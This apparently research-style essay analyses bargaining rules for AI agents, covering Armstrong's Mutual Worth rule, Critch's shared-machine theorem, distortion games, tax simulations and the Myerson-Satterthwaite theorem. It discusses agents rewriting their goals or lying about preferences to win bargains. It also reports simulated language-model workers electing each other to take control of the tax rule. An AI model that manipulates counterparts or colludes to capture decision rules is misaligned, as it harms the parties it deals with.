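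In the linear case, a deeper veil of ignorance also gives Alice no reason to prefer Armstrong's rule to one that transfers nothing. Suppose she doesn't know whether she'll be the rich party or the poor one. When resources only change hands, one side loses exactly what the other gains, so she expects to break even under both rules.

Harsanyi's other well-known result, from 1955, doesn't rely on the veil of ignorance. In *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024) summarise it as showing that the only way to combine individual preferences into a social preference with certain desirable properties is to take a weighted average of individual utilities. They argue that welfare analysis built on this result can overlook how gains are distributed. A more basic problem for a bargainer is that the theorem doesn't specify the weights, and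 some weights would ruin her.

### Settling the deal early

A better case for adding utilities comes from the timing of agreements. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, compared choosing before and after an uncertainty resolves. His linearity condition requires, roughly, that settling early give everyone the same expected payoff as settling later. Myerson proved that any linear rule that always picks a Pareto optimal outcome must be utilitarian, meaning that it maximises a weighted sum of utilities. If linearity is weakened to concavity, and Nash's requirement that removing unchosen options should not change the choice is added, the rule must be either utilitarian or egalitarian. An egalitarian rule equalises the parties' gains.

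In the earlier table, what the two parties get from the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution depends on when they apply it. If they wait to see which of the two mirror-image situations they face, each gets 0.60. If they apply it beforehand, to expected payoffs across both situations, they can promise to take the deal with the largest total each time, and each expects 0.65. Maximizing a weighted sum of payoffs with fixed weights selects the same deals either way.

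Armstrong's rule doesn't have fixed weights, however. Suppose Alice has 100 units and Bob will turn out to have either 1 or 10,000, with equal probability. If they apply the rule after learning which, Alice gains 1 or loses 100, an average loss of 49.5. If they apply it before, Alice could gain 5,000.5 on average by controlling Bob, and he could gain 100 by controlling her. A unit then counts for far more on Bob's scale, and Alice gives up all 100 units in both cases. She loses 50.5 more units on average than if they had waited, so Myerson's linearity condition fails.

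Armstrong listed a related problem as the most important question for further research. He asked what happens when several parties meet at different times and rescale their utilities at each meeting, and whether the order of the meetings matters.

Two later works argue for a scaled sum from related conditions. *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency* (2018) derives it by replacing Nash's condition on removed options with a weak form of linearity, and finds that it is efficient ex ante over a lottery of future problems, unlike the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, requires that randomising over different actions make parties neither strictly better off nor strictly worse off, a condition that both of those solutions violate. These results give a designer a reason to prefer sums for choosing among acceptable deals, but they don't establish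 whether a deal below someone's default is acceptable.

### Treutlein's case against the rule

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, considered Armstrong's rule for bargains between agents in parts of the universe so far apart that they can never communicate. Each agent may still treat its own choice as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose, and so have reason to help advance their goals. Nobody can enforce such a bargain, so every agent has to want to take part.

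Treutlein therefore requires that each party expect to gain, and rejects Armstrong's rule because it doesn't ensure this. He applies the requirement even to agents that know very little about the other parties. Such agents must still have some beliefs, and they'll decline a deal if those beliefs lead them to expect a loss.

He illustrates the danger with another scaling method, which divides each party's utility by a measure of how much it varies across outcomes. In his example, two players each choose between two actions.

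| Choices (player 1, player 2) | Player 1's utility | Player 2's utility |
|---|---|---|
| a, a | 0 | 0 |
| a, b | −3 | −1 |
| b, a | −1 | 3 |
| b, b | −4 | 2 |

Without a compromise, both players choose a and get 0. The two utilities vary by the same amount, so scaling doesn't change their relative weight, and the sum is largest when player 1 chooses b. Player 1 then loses 1 so that player 2 can gain 3, and player 2 can't compensate player 1, since its other action would only hurt player 1 more. Armstrong's bound on losses would protect player 1, because player 1 has nothing to gain from player 2.

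Armstrong could reply to the demand for expected gains that, on his prior, every party does expect to gain. Treutlein's other objections don't depend on the prior. One is that maximising a sum is no special merit, because the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions also maximise some weighted sum. Their weights depend on the whole set of possible deals, and Treutlein sees no reason why that should be a disadvantage.

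He also points out that parties can apply the Nash solution to their expectations over many possible encounters, rather than to each one separately. This removes most of the appeal of the mirror-image argument. Suppose two parties are equally likely to face the situation with deals (1/2, −1/4) and (0.1, 0.1) or its mirror image. If they apply the Nash solution in advance, they agree to take the lopsided deal each time, and each expects 0.125, the same as under Armstrong's rule.

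So a party can have a sound reason to accept losses in some encounters, and it doesn't need Armstrong's rule to get the benefit. When Alice applies the Nash solution to her expectations, she accepts an occasional loss only because she expects the whole arrangement to leave her better off. The practical difficulty is that the parties have to agree before they know which situation they are in, and strangers who meet only once have no chance to do that.

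### Two principals who share one AI system

People who jointly build an AI system do have that chance, since they choose its policy before it acts. But they may disagree about what it will encounter, and Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that neither of Harsanyi's theorems extends well to economists' standard framework, in which people may assign their own probabilities to events.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what a shared machine must do in this situation if its policy is to be Pareto optimal, with each party judging the policy by its own beliefs. He assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. At every step, the machine must choose the action that maximises

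w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂.

The parties agreed on the weights w₁ and w₂ at the start. P₁ is the probability that the first party assigned to everything the machine has observed so far, given the machine's actions. E₁ is the utility that the first party expects from now on. P₂ and E₂ are the same quantities for the second party. If one party assigned twice the probability to the observations that the other did, the weight of its interests relative to the other's is double what it was at the start.

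In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice thinks the cake has a 90% chance of looking red to the robot's sensor and a 10% chance of looking green. Bob believes the reverse.

| Robot's policy | If red (Alice, Bob) | If green (Alice, Bob) | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
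| Always halve the cake | 20, 20 | 20, 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Equal starting weights | 30, 0 | 0, 30 | 27 | 27 |
| Starting weight of 0.85 for Alice | 30, 0 | 20, 20 | 29 | 18 |

With equal starting weights, a red reading shifts the weights to 9 to 1 in Alice's favour, and she gets the whole cake. A green reading does the same for Bob. Each expects 27, so both prefer this policy to halving the cake. If each would have had half a cake without a deal, both expect to gain from the deal, though one of them is certain to end up with nothing.

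No robot with fixed weights can match this. Apart from ties, such a robot either always favours the same person or always halves the cake, depending on its weights. Critch proves that at least one of the two people must then expect less than 27. Armstrong's merged agents also use fixed weights, so they have the same problem if their beliefs differ.

But the bet is a gain only according to Alice's and Bob's own beliefs. Halving the cake produces 40 units of utility in total, while giving all of it to one person produces 30. If red and green readings are equally common, Alice and Bob each have a true expected utility of 15, less than the 20 from half the cake. If Alice's probabilities are correct, Bob's true expected utility is 3.

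The losses can also build up, since the machine adjusts the weights after each observation. Suppose Alice expects red 60% of the time and Bob 40%, a much milder disagreement. After 60 red readings and 40 green ones, Alice's weight has grown by a factor of about 3,300 relative to Bob's, and from then on the machine works almost entirely for her.

Critch does not recommend building machines this way. In an interview with Daniel Filan, he described the theorem as partly a negative result. He compared the policy to a series of small bets over control of the machine, in which the party with false beliefs keeps losing. That party joined the deal because it was willing to bet on those beliefs. Critch worried that people would adopt the formula because it looks excellent to each of them at the start, and that some would suffer badly for having been wrong.

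Filan suggested that people already tolerate institutions that reward better information, such as the stock market. Critch doubted that this tolerance is so widespread, and mentioned the Occupy Wall Street protests. He would like the parties to share information before they commit. He still values Pareto optimality, because a plan that wastes possible gains is more likely to give someone less than they could get without a deal and drive them away. War between countries that failed to agree on a shared system could be much worse than an unfair agreement.

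### Pareto optimality and the parties' alternatives

In his 2017 paper, Critch lists "BATNA dominance" first among the problems his theorem leaves open. He notes that a machine that serves one party and ignores the other is Pareto optimal, yet no one would expect two nations to agree to build it. His formula contains no term for what each party would get without a deal.

The last row of the cake table shows that a party can do worse than it would without a deal, even when it has a positive weight. With a starting weight of 0.85, Alice gets the whole cake after a red reading and half of it after a green one. The policy is Pareto optimal, but Bob expects only 18 from it. If he could have had half a cake without the deal, then by his own estimate the deal leaves him worse off before the robot has looked at the cake.

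Choosing better weights may not be enough, because a straight edge can make many policies tie for best, as in Alice and Bob's joint venture. Some of those policies may leave a party below its BATNA. Critch suggests changing the utility functions very slightly so that the edge curves and the tie disappears.

Even a policy that beats both parties' BATNAs does so only by their own estimates. Bob would accept equal starting weights because he expects 27 and could get only 20 elsewhere. But if Alice is right about the sensor, he has a 90% chance of getting no cake.

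## How forced redistribution changes what agents do

In the examples so far, the parties have fixed holdings and preferences and report both honestly. But a capable agent that knows a rule will take from some parties and give to others would prepare for it. It can turn down gains that would put it among those the rule takes from, change its own goals, choose whom it meets, or lie about what it wants. Commenters on Armstrong's rule raised most of these possibilities, and Armstrong worked out how much a liar can gain.

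### Turning down a gain for both sides

Alice holds 101 units of a resource, Carol holds 100, and both value it linearly. The Mutual Worth solution gives everything to the richer of two linear parties, so Alice expects to end up with all 201 units. Before they bargain, Alice receives an offer that would give her 10 more units and Carol 12 more. If she accepts, she will hold 111 units and Carol 112, and Carol will end up with all 223. So Alice declines an offer that would have made both of them richer before bargaining.

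Alice will decline any offer that gives Carol over 1 unit more than it gives Alice. Carol expects to end up with nothing, so she would welcome a fire that destroyed 10 of her own units and 12 of Alice's. She would then hold 90 units to Alice's 89, and the rule would give her all 179. If Carol started with only 50 units, she would have no reason to produce up to 40 more, because Alice would still be richer and would get those too.

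All of this assumes linear utility, which makes the whole outcome depend on who is slightly richer. If Alice and Carol instead value the resource by its square root, Alice accepts the offer, because she ends up with about 110.3 units if she accepts and about 101.7 if she declines. Armstrong usually replies that real parties have diminishing returns, and that reply works well here.

The commenter who devised the example suggested setting the default point before the offer arrives and treating Alice's response to it as one of the decisions she brings to the bargain. Alice then accepts the offer, and the rule gives her all 223 units. This saves the 22 units, but Carol still loses everything.

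Under the Nash solution, Alice accepts the offer even if the default point comes afterwards, because nobody can take her 10 units away. But rules that respect the default can also give a party a reason to refuse an improvement. Suppose Alice and Carol can earn 40 together and nothing apart, so the Nash solution gives each of them 20. Someone then offers them solo jobs, worth 2 to Alice and 10 to Carol, which they must give up to work together. The jobs improve both defaults but add nothing to the 40, so the Nash solution becomes 16 for Alice and 24 for Carol, and Alice would rather the jobs didn't exist. Her loss is much milder than under Armstrong's rule, since she still gets far more than the 2 she could get alone.

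### Wanting less

In Armstrong's sum, a party gets more weight if it has less to gain from the other party. One commenter concluded that if everyone used the rule, an agent would benefit from modifying its own utility function to care very little about things it doesn't expect to control.

An agent can gain a lot from a small change to its goals. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold 100 units and value them linearly, so the rule ranks every division of the 200 units equally. Alice then alters her goals so that she has no use for more than 199 units. The most she could gain from Bob is now 99 units, while he could still gain 100 from her. One unit therefore counts for 1/99 on her scale and 1/100 on his, so the rule moves 99 units from Bob to Alice. She ends up with 199 units, which her original goals value at nearly twice what she had before.

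Bob can respond by no longer valuing anything beyond 198 units. He then gets 198 and Alice gets 2. They can keep undercutting each other until neither wants much more than the 100 units it started with. The winner then gains about one unit, and both agents have lost interest in most of what they could have earned by trading.

Agents also have a defensive reason to want less. Under Armstrong's bound on losses, an agent that has 100 units and no use for more than 101 can lose at most 1. An agent could therefore choose to want less without any wish to exploit anyone, even though doing so also raises its weight.

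People can't easily stop wanting things, but a designer can write a bargaining agent's utility function with narrower goals than hers, keep her own, and collect what the agent wins.

### Looking for partners who must pay

Suppose Alice holds 1,000 units, and she and everyone she might meet have utility linear in units. If she meets someone who holds 100 units, she gains 100. She would therefore spend up to 100 units to find that person, and he would spend up to 100 to avoid her, though neither expense produces anything.

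A commenter imagined a world where an all-powerful being enforced Armstrong's rule. He predicted that agents would do best by changing their goals and seeking out partners whom the rule would require to compensate them, and that these efforts would soon use up a growing share of all resources. He said he reached this prediction by working through the scenario, but he gave no model.

Simple arithmetic supports part of the prediction. A linear agent loses out if it spends more than its lead over the partner it is looking for. If Alice holds 101 units and spends 40 of them tracking down Carol, who holds 100, she arrives poorer than Carol and loses the rest. Searching therefore benefits agents that are already far ahead the most, and each success widens their lead and lets them spend more on the next search. This can't go on forever, because the supply of poorer partners shrinks. Agents with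 modest wants don't need to be rich, as Wei Dai's example of the easily satisfied Bob showed.

The prediction also depends on the enforcement the commenter assumed. If parties can refuse any deal that leaves them worse off than the default, nobody has to accept a loss, so an agent gains nothing by looking for people to impose one on.

### How much a liar can gain

Suppose a bargaining rule depends only on the default point and the two reported utility functions. Alice reports hers honestly. Bob knows her utility function and can report whatever he likes. Armstrong proved that if Bob lies well, he can do about as well as the rule allows anyone to do.

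Call a deal admissible if there is some possible partner, with some utility function, for whom the rule would select that deal when paired with Alice. The proof then takes four steps:

1. Bob finds the admissible deal that he truly likes best.
2. Because the deal is admissible, some utility function would lead the rule to select it.
3. Bob reports that utility function as his own.
4. The rule can't tell Bob from a partner who really has those preferences, so it selects the deal.

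Choosing a bargaining rule therefore only determines which deals a well-informed liar can choose from. Bob can usually get the deal he wants by claiming to hate every other deal. Suppose there are four possible deals, and reaching no deal is worth 0 to both parties.

| Deal | Worth to Alice | Worth to Bob | Bob's claims under the Nash solution | Bob's claims under Mutual Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
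| P | 6 | 2 | −40 | −9 |
| Q | 4 | 6 | −40 | −9 |
| R | 1 | 8 | 8 | −9 |
| S | −5 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

If Alice and Bob are honest, both rules select Q. Under the Nash solution, Bob can't get S, because it would leave Alice below her default. But he can get R by claiming that P and Q are worth −40 to him. R then appears to be the only deal that benefits both of them, and Alice gets 1 instead of 4.

A smaller lie wouldn't quite work. If Bob claimed that P and Q were worth −10, the Nash solution would be a lottery with about a 12% chance of P, because Alice likes P so much more than R. Armstrong notes that Bob may have to exaggerate a lot to avoid such lotteries. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, Bob also has to adjust his claim about R, so that it seems to give both parties the same fraction of their possible gains. Armstrong thinks lying is especially bad for this solution, which gives up some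 total value for fairness but is still unfair to anyone bargaining with a liar.

The Mutual Worth solution gives Bob more deals to choose from. If each party's utopia point is its best deal in the table, those points are worth 6 to Alice and 9 to Bob. Divided by these values, S is worth −5/6 to Alice and 1 to Bob, for a total of 1/6. Bob claims that every other deal is worth −9 to him, or −1 when scaled. The total is then 0 for P and negative for Q and R, so the rule selects S and Alice loses 5.

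Lying is more dangerous when the bargaining rule permits losses. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions use Alice's own honest report to compare each deal with her default, so Bob's lies can take nearly all of her gain but can't push her below the default. Under Armstrong's rule, Bob can choose any deal with a scaled value to Alice above −1, which means her loss must be smaller than the most she could have gained. He could not force her into a deal worth −7, since she could have gained at most 6.

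### Rules that don't reward lying

Bob gains nothing from being able to choose among admissible deals if honesty already gets him the best one. This is the case under random dictatorship, where a lottery picks one party to decide everything. Bob's report matters only if he wins, and then he wants his true favourite. Armstrong suspected that only variants of this rule give the parties no incentive to lie.

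A theorem in social choice theory largely supports him, though it adds rules under which only two outcomes are possible. The difference matters a great deal to a party that wants to avoid losses, because under random dictatorship Alice with her $1,000 and Bob with his $1,100 would draw lots for the whole $2,100, and the loser would end up with nothing.

A fixed price is an example of the two-outcome case. Suppose a seller values a good at $40, a buyer values it at $90, and the price is $60 whatever either says. Each can only agree or refuse, so neither gains by lying, and neither can end up below the default. But if the price is $100, the buyer refuses, although any price between $40 and $90 would have suited both. Armstrong called accepting such limits "the counsel of despair", since it protects a party by giving up most of the gains from trade. He also noted that people do it all the time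 when they name a price without asking what the other side would pay.

### When both sides lie

If Alice and Bob both lie the way Bob did, they usually end up at the default. Alice claims that P is the only deal she could accept, and Bob says the same about R. No deal then appears to benefit both of them, so each gets 0, although Q would have given them 4 and 6. Armstrong noted one exception, when a single deal is better for both parties than all the others. He suggested studying whether repeated lying and counter-lying would settle into an equilibrium.

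Economists had already studied this question for several decades as distortion games. In a distortion game, each party chooses a utility function to report, the bargaining rule selects a deal based on the reports, and the parties value the deal by their true utilities. The results are much more encouraging than Armstrong's, mainly because the models limit what a party can report.

In the simplest case, two parties use the Nash solution to divide a single good. Both must claim to be risk-averse or risk-neutral, meaning that each extra unit is worth no more to them than the last. The Nash solution gives less to a party that appears more risk-averse. If Alice's true utility is the square root of her share and Bob's is linear, Alice gets a third if she is honest and half if she claims that hers is linear too. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*,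 found that each party does best by claiming linear utility, whatever the other claims. The good is therefore divided equally, so lying helps the party that would have received less if both had been honest.

That result depends on the usual rule that parties can't claim to enjoy risk. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, dropped the rule because he saw no reason why someone willing to lie would follow it. If the two reports were incompatible, a coin toss decided who got everything. He found many equilibria, including every efficient division that both parties like at least as much as the coin toss. In his main example, the more risk-averse party gets a third if both are honest. With the rule, it gets half by claiming to be less risk-averse, while the other party still does best to tell the truth. Without the rule, the more risk-averse party can get anything from a quarter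 to a half. A party that commits to its lie first can choose the end of the range it prefers, and an agent that can publish its code can easily commit.

When parties bargain over several goods, they can also lie about which goods they prefer. Sobel (1981) showed in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* that these lies can lead to the same division as a market in which both parties have equal budgets, prices are set so that everything sells, and each party buys the bundle it likes best. For a class of bargaining rules that includes the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, this division is an equilibrium outcome when parties choose which preferences to report.

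The parties produce this result by falsely claiming that their utilities are linear and that they value the goods at the same rates, for instance one apple at two pears. Those rates work like prices. If the claims were true, each party would be indifferent between bundles with the same total value, so the rule treats many divisions as tied. It can therefore choose one that gives each party the bundle it truly prefers among those of equal claimed value.

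In Sobel's model, the parties divide a common stock. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, extended the result to parties who bring their own goods, which is closer to trade between AI agents. His theorem covers every rule that is Pareto optimal and individually rational. Any market outcome in which each party's budget equals the value of what it brought is an equilibrium of the lying game. With two parties, every equilibrium in which both choose linear lies is also such a market outcome. With more parties, this converse also assumes that everyone prefers having some of every good to lacking any one of them. If the lies would leave a party without one of the goods, it does better by telling the truth, because an individually rational rule then guarantees it at least what it brought.

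*Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) gave axioms for adding utilities on the 0-to-1 scale that Armstrong called very silly. *Manipulation of preferences and relative utilitarianism* (Sobel, 2001) showed that the equal-budget market outcomes are equilibria of the lying game under this rule as well. The 1998 working paper of the same title adds that, under certain conditions, there are no other equilibria in which the parties avoid randomising.

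So summing utilities does not by itself make lying disastrous. But nobody in Sobel's setting owns anything at the start, so there is nothing to take from them. Kıbrıs allows for ownership, but his theorem excludes any rule that can push a party below its default. Neither result covers the Mutual Worth solution for parties that already own property, which is where Armstrong's liar can do the most damage.

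The economists' liars also have less freedom than Armstrong's. They must say that more of every good is better, and that their utilities don't curve upward. Under those limits, Bob could not claim that a bundle of useful goods was worth −40 to him. Some restrictions of this kind are easy to justify when two firms are dividing money, because each can safely assume that the other wants more of it. They are harder to justify when agents bargain over policies or each other's future decisions, where almost any preference is possible.

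Even in Kıbrıs's setting, a good outcome isn't guaranteed. The parties may choose lies that aren't linear, and he warns that the outcome may then not even be Pareto optimal. The theorem also doesn't cover how two strangers would find matching lies.

### What helps against lying

Fixing the default beforehand solves Alice's problem with Carol's 12 units, but it doesn't prevent lying. Armstrong pointed out that his proofs work whether the default comes from the parties' reports or from outside. In the example with deals P to S, the default was fixed at 0 from the beginning. A fixed default also still lets agents change their goals, and if they know when it will be set, they can refuse offers or build up their holdings before then.

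Another remedy is to find out what the other side really wants. People do this by watching each other's reactions and asking about past dealings, and AI agents might be able to inspect each other's code. Alice could then see that Q is worth 6 to Bob and ignore his claim of −40. Armstrong suggests also refusing to trade with anyone whose preferences are hard to verify.

Inspection is much less useful against an agent that has actually changed its goals. If Bob has rewritten his utility function so that he has no use for more than 199 units, Alice will find that this is true when she reads his code. One proposal is to bargain with such an agent as though it still had its original goals, and with a newly built agent as though it had its creator's goals. Alice would then need to know Bob's history, including who built him and why, as well as his current code. She would also have to distinguish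 a strategic change from an innocent one.

Bob's lie is riskier when preferences are hidden. Suppose he doesn't know whether R is worth 1 or −2 to Alice. If he is honest, he gets Q in both cases, worth 6 to him. If he claims that P and Q are worth −40 to him, he gets 8 if Alice likes R and nothing if she doesn't. Lying gets him more on average only if he is more than 75% sure that she likes R.

But some lies don't require any knowledge of the other party. In Crawford and Varian's case, claiming to have a linear utility function is the best strategy against everyone. Hiding utility functions is also difficult in practice, because the rule can't find a deal without both of them. Someone has to see them, and Alice must trust that person not to tell Bob.

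Having many partners has a similar effect. If Bob has to publish one utility function and use it with everyone, a claim that gets him more from Alice could ruin his deals with people who dislike R. He can avoid this problem by telling each partner something different, unless they compare what he has told them. Repeated dealings also help, since people become more sceptical of someone who has deceived them before. Armstrong didn't identify a best bargaining rule, but he thought it might be the one that best combines little reward for lying with large gains from trade when neither side knows the other's preferences.

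### Learning agents that pay taxes

Simulations of taxation come closest to testing how agents respond to forced transfers. In them, a planner taxes each agent's income and shares out the revenue, while the agents learn how to act under the planner's rules. A tax is not a bargaining rule, and it usually moves money from rich to poor, whereas Armstrong's rule often does the opposite among linear parties. The simulated agents also have fixed utility functions and don't report them to anyone, so the simulations can't test the predictions about changing goals or lying about them. They can show whether agents work less or rearrange their affairs when they expect to pay.

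*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known early example. Its agents, some more skilled than others, moved around a small map, gathered wood and stone, traded, and built houses to earn coins. They learned by reinforcement learning, trying actions and repeating those that brought higher rewards, first without taxes and then for 400 million further steps with them. A planner, also a learning program, set a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. It could see what agents owned but not how skilled they were, and was trained to maximise equality multiplied by total income.

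The planner scored 16% higher on that measure than the next best system, a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez that sets tax rates according to the spread of incomes and how strongly people react to taxes. Compared with no taxes, the learned taxes raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%. Every tax system that Zheng and colleagues tried lowered productivity. When they shared all income equally, they got perfect equality but very little production. An agent in that economy gains almost nothing by working harder, much like Carol with her 50 units.

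The agents also learned to avoid tax by shifting income between tax periods. Suppose the rate is 50% on the first 100 coins earned in a period and 20% on anything above that. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two periods pays 100 in total. If it earns nothing in one period and 200 in the other, it pays only 70. The agent lowers its tax by changing what it does, without hiding any income, much as Alice did when she declined the offer. Zheng and colleagues report that their planner's taxes still performed well.

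The size of the planner's advantage depended on the simulated economy. In a later version of the work, *The AI Economist* (2021), the learned taxes beat the Saez formula on equality times productivity by over 12% with four agents and by 8.6% with ten. On total utility, they beat it by over 8% with four agents and by 2% with ten.

Newer simulations use language models instead of agents that learn from scratch. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave each of 100 simulated workers a short written biography and skills based on US census data. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, chose each worker's weekly hours. Another copy of the model acted as the planner and adjusted the tax rates once per simulated tax year. All revenue went back to the workers in equal shares.

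With the seven US tax brackets, the planner's taxes raised social welfare by 93% over the actual US rates, and a schedule based on Saez's approach raised it by 114%. Karten and colleagues say in their abstract that the planner improves on Saez solutions, but the Saez schedule did better in both of the main tests. They had tuned that schedule by starting from the planner's own result. *TaxAgent* (2025), by contrast, reports that another language-model planner achieved the best social outcome of four tax systems, including Saez's. The findings may not conflict, because the Saez formula depends on estimates of how people react to taxes, which can be good or bad.

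The evidence that workers in *LLM Economist* changed their behaviour is fairly weak. They took up to about 120 simulated days to adjust their hours after a tax change, and the distribution of pre-tax income stayed stable. In a simpler test with three tax brackets, the planner chose lower rates than the Saez schedule, which kept people working more but redistributed less. Simulated entrepreneurs became dissatisfied when they worked over 50 hours a week and reached higher tax rates. But the entrepreneur in the sample biography already feels that higher taxes punish success, so the model may have been following its instructions.

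Karten and colleagues also let the workers vote on who would set the taxes. In one run with three workers, two of them repeatedly elected each other. Each kept a utility of around 8,000, while the third had about 25% less. The two profited from forced transfers by taking control of the rule itself, a possibility that the commenters on Armstrong's rule had not discussed. In a run with 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare rose or fell depending on who had won. A single run with three workers is only an illustration, but it shows why it matters whether a party can walk away. The third worker could work fewer hours but could not leave the economy.

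## Theorems on what a guarantee against loss costs

The outvoted worker in that simulation lacked the simplest guarantee against loss, a right to refuse. This right lets a party avoid deals it expects to lose from, but it doesn't help an agent that misjudges what a deal is worth. It also doesn't entitle anyone to a share of the gains or protect a party from what the other side does after a refusal. And when every party can block a deal, some deals that would have benefited everyone fall through.

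### Private information

In his 1950 theory, Nash assumed that each party fully knows the other's preferences, so a beneficial deal never fails because someone guessed wrong. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, dropped that assumption. In their model, a seller owns one object that a buyer may want. Each knows what the object is worth to itself, but knows only the probabilities of the other's possible valuations. They proved that no bargaining procedure can meet all four of these conditions:

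- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and never otherwise.
- Each party does best by reporting its valuation honestly, if the other does so too.
- Each party, knowing its own valuation, expects at least to break even.
- No outsider puts in money.

The theorem assumes that the two valuations are independent and that neither party is risk-averse. It also assumes that each valuation could fall anywhere in some interval, and that the two intervals overlap. The third condition is that each party can refuse to take part before learning the other's valuation. It only requires that a party not lose on average, so a procedure can satisfy it and still leave a party worse off in a particular trade.

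The theorem applies to any bargaining game, however many rounds it has. A machine could take both parties' reported valuations and then play the game for them exactly as they would have played it. If a party could gain by lying to the machine, it could also have gained by playing the original game differently, which can't happen in equilibrium. So some procedure with honest reports can achieve whatever a bargaining game can achieve in equilibrium, and the theorem covers all such procedures.

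Suppose the seller's cost, c (the value of what it gives up), and the buyer's value, v, are each equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. Trade would be worthwhile half the time. If every worthwhile trade happened, the average gain per encounter would be 1/6, counting encounters without a trade as zero.

The best the two can do by themselves is 9/64, or about 84% of that. They can reach it with a game in which both name a price at the same time, and trade at the average if the buyer's price is at least the seller's. Chatterjee and Samuelson had found an equilibrium of this game in which the seller asks for 2c/3 + 1/4 and the buyer offers 2v/3 + 1/12, so they trade only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4. If the object costs the seller 0.4 and is worth 0.6 to the buyer, the seller asks for about 0.52, the buyer offers about 0.48, and they don't trade, losing a gain of 0.2. The equilibrium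 rules out about 44% of the worthwhile trades, the ones with the least to gain.

| Procedure | Trade happens when | Average total gain | Share of 1/6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both name a price and split the difference | v is at least c + 1/4 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | c is below 1/2 and v is above it | 1/8 | 75% |
| Seller makes one final offer | v is at least (1 + c)/2 | 1/8 | 75% |
| Broker maximises its own profit | v is at least c + 1/2 | 1/12 | 50% |

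In the last row, the two parties can trade only through a broker, which sets the terms to suit itself. Half the possible gains are lost, and the broker keeps half of the rest. This should worry anyone who plans to let AI agents trade through a private platform.

An outside subsidy could restore full efficiency. Suppose the buyer pays the seller's reported cost, the seller receives the buyer's reported value, and an outsider covers the difference. Neither party's report affects its own price, so neither gains by lying. With a value of 0.9 and a cost of 0.4, the buyer pays 0.4, the seller receives 0.9 and the outsider pays 0.5. On average the outsider pays 1/6, which equals the entire average gain from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no procedure can do the same with a smaller average subsidy.

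The other way to get full efficiency is to drop the right to refuse. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet had already found efficient procedures that need no subsidy, but some parties expect to lose from them. In the uniform case, one such procedure transfers the object whenever v is greater than c, and has the buyer pay 1/4 + (v² − c²)/2 whether or not it gets the object. If this figure is negative, the seller pays the buyer. A buyer that values the object at 0 pays 1/12 on average and gains nothing. Every buyer with a value below about 0.41 expects to lose, and so does every seller with a cost above about 0.59.

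Before they know their own valuations, however, both parties should prefer the compulsory procedure, because each expects about 0.083 from it, compared with 0.070 from the best voluntary one. Two agents that expect to trade many times, at values that vary from day to day, could sensibly give up the right to refuse individual deals and keep only the right to refuse the whole arrangement. How much a guarantee against loss reduces the parties' expected gains therefore depends a lot on when they can use it.

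### Ways around the theorem

Some exceptions to the impossibility result depend on the possible costs and values and have nothing to do with AI. If the seller's cost is always 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is always 0 or 3, every worthwhile trade happens at a fixed price of 2. Myerson and Satterthwaite gave this example and added that the impossibility result applies again if there is even a small chance of costs and values in between.

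Trade is more robust when there is a gap between the range of costs and the range of values. If costs run from 0 to 1 and values from 1.2 to 2.2, a price of 1.1 always suits both sides. But *Bargaining among partners* (Loertscher and Marx, 2024) shows that a small gap isn't enough if one side has much more bargaining power. A seller with a cost of 0.5 that can make one take-it-or-leave-it offer will ask for 1.35 and lose every buyer with a value below that. When the gap is large enough, bargaining power affects only how the gains are divided.

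Shared ownership also helps. Suppose two agents each own half of a block of computing time, and each privately values the whole block at between 0 and 1. Both name a price for the whole block, and the higher bidder buys the other's half for half the average of the two prices. Neither knows in advance whether it will buy or sell, so overstating or understating its value can backfire. If the values are uniformly distributed, the block always goes to the agent that values it more, and both expect to gain. Loertscher and Marx find that when the agents' ranges of possible values overlap, this kind of efficiency requires equal bargaining power but not equal shares.

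Large markets come close to full efficiency without any of this. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites results in which efficiency losses approach zero as the number of buyers and sellers grows. The theorem therefore matters most for one-off deals between two agents with no other trading partners, and little for an agent that buys a standard good from hundreds of sellers.

Greater intelligence doesn't remove the problem, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues for bargaining failures in general. These failures arise because each side risks a refusal in the hope of better terms, and a more capable agent has the same reason to take that risk.

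Verification is more promising, since the theorem doesn't apply if each agent can see the other's true valuation. But an agent's valuation usually comes from its principal. Suppose a buyer's agent and a seller's agent open their code to each other, read each other's price limits and split the difference. Each principal then has a reason to give its agent a false limit. A seller with a cost of 0.4 would enter about 0.52, as it would when haggling in person. The principals are playing the same split-the-difference game as before and lose the same trades. For the theorem not to apply, the agents would have to verify what the deal is worth to their principals.

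Some of that can be checked. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) models agents that can hide a capability or an information source but can't fake one they lack. In this model, the agents' objectives and beliefs may be unverifiable. For instance, a seller with a rival bid of 0.6 could show the signed bid, but a buyer can't prove in a similar way that it has no other supplier.

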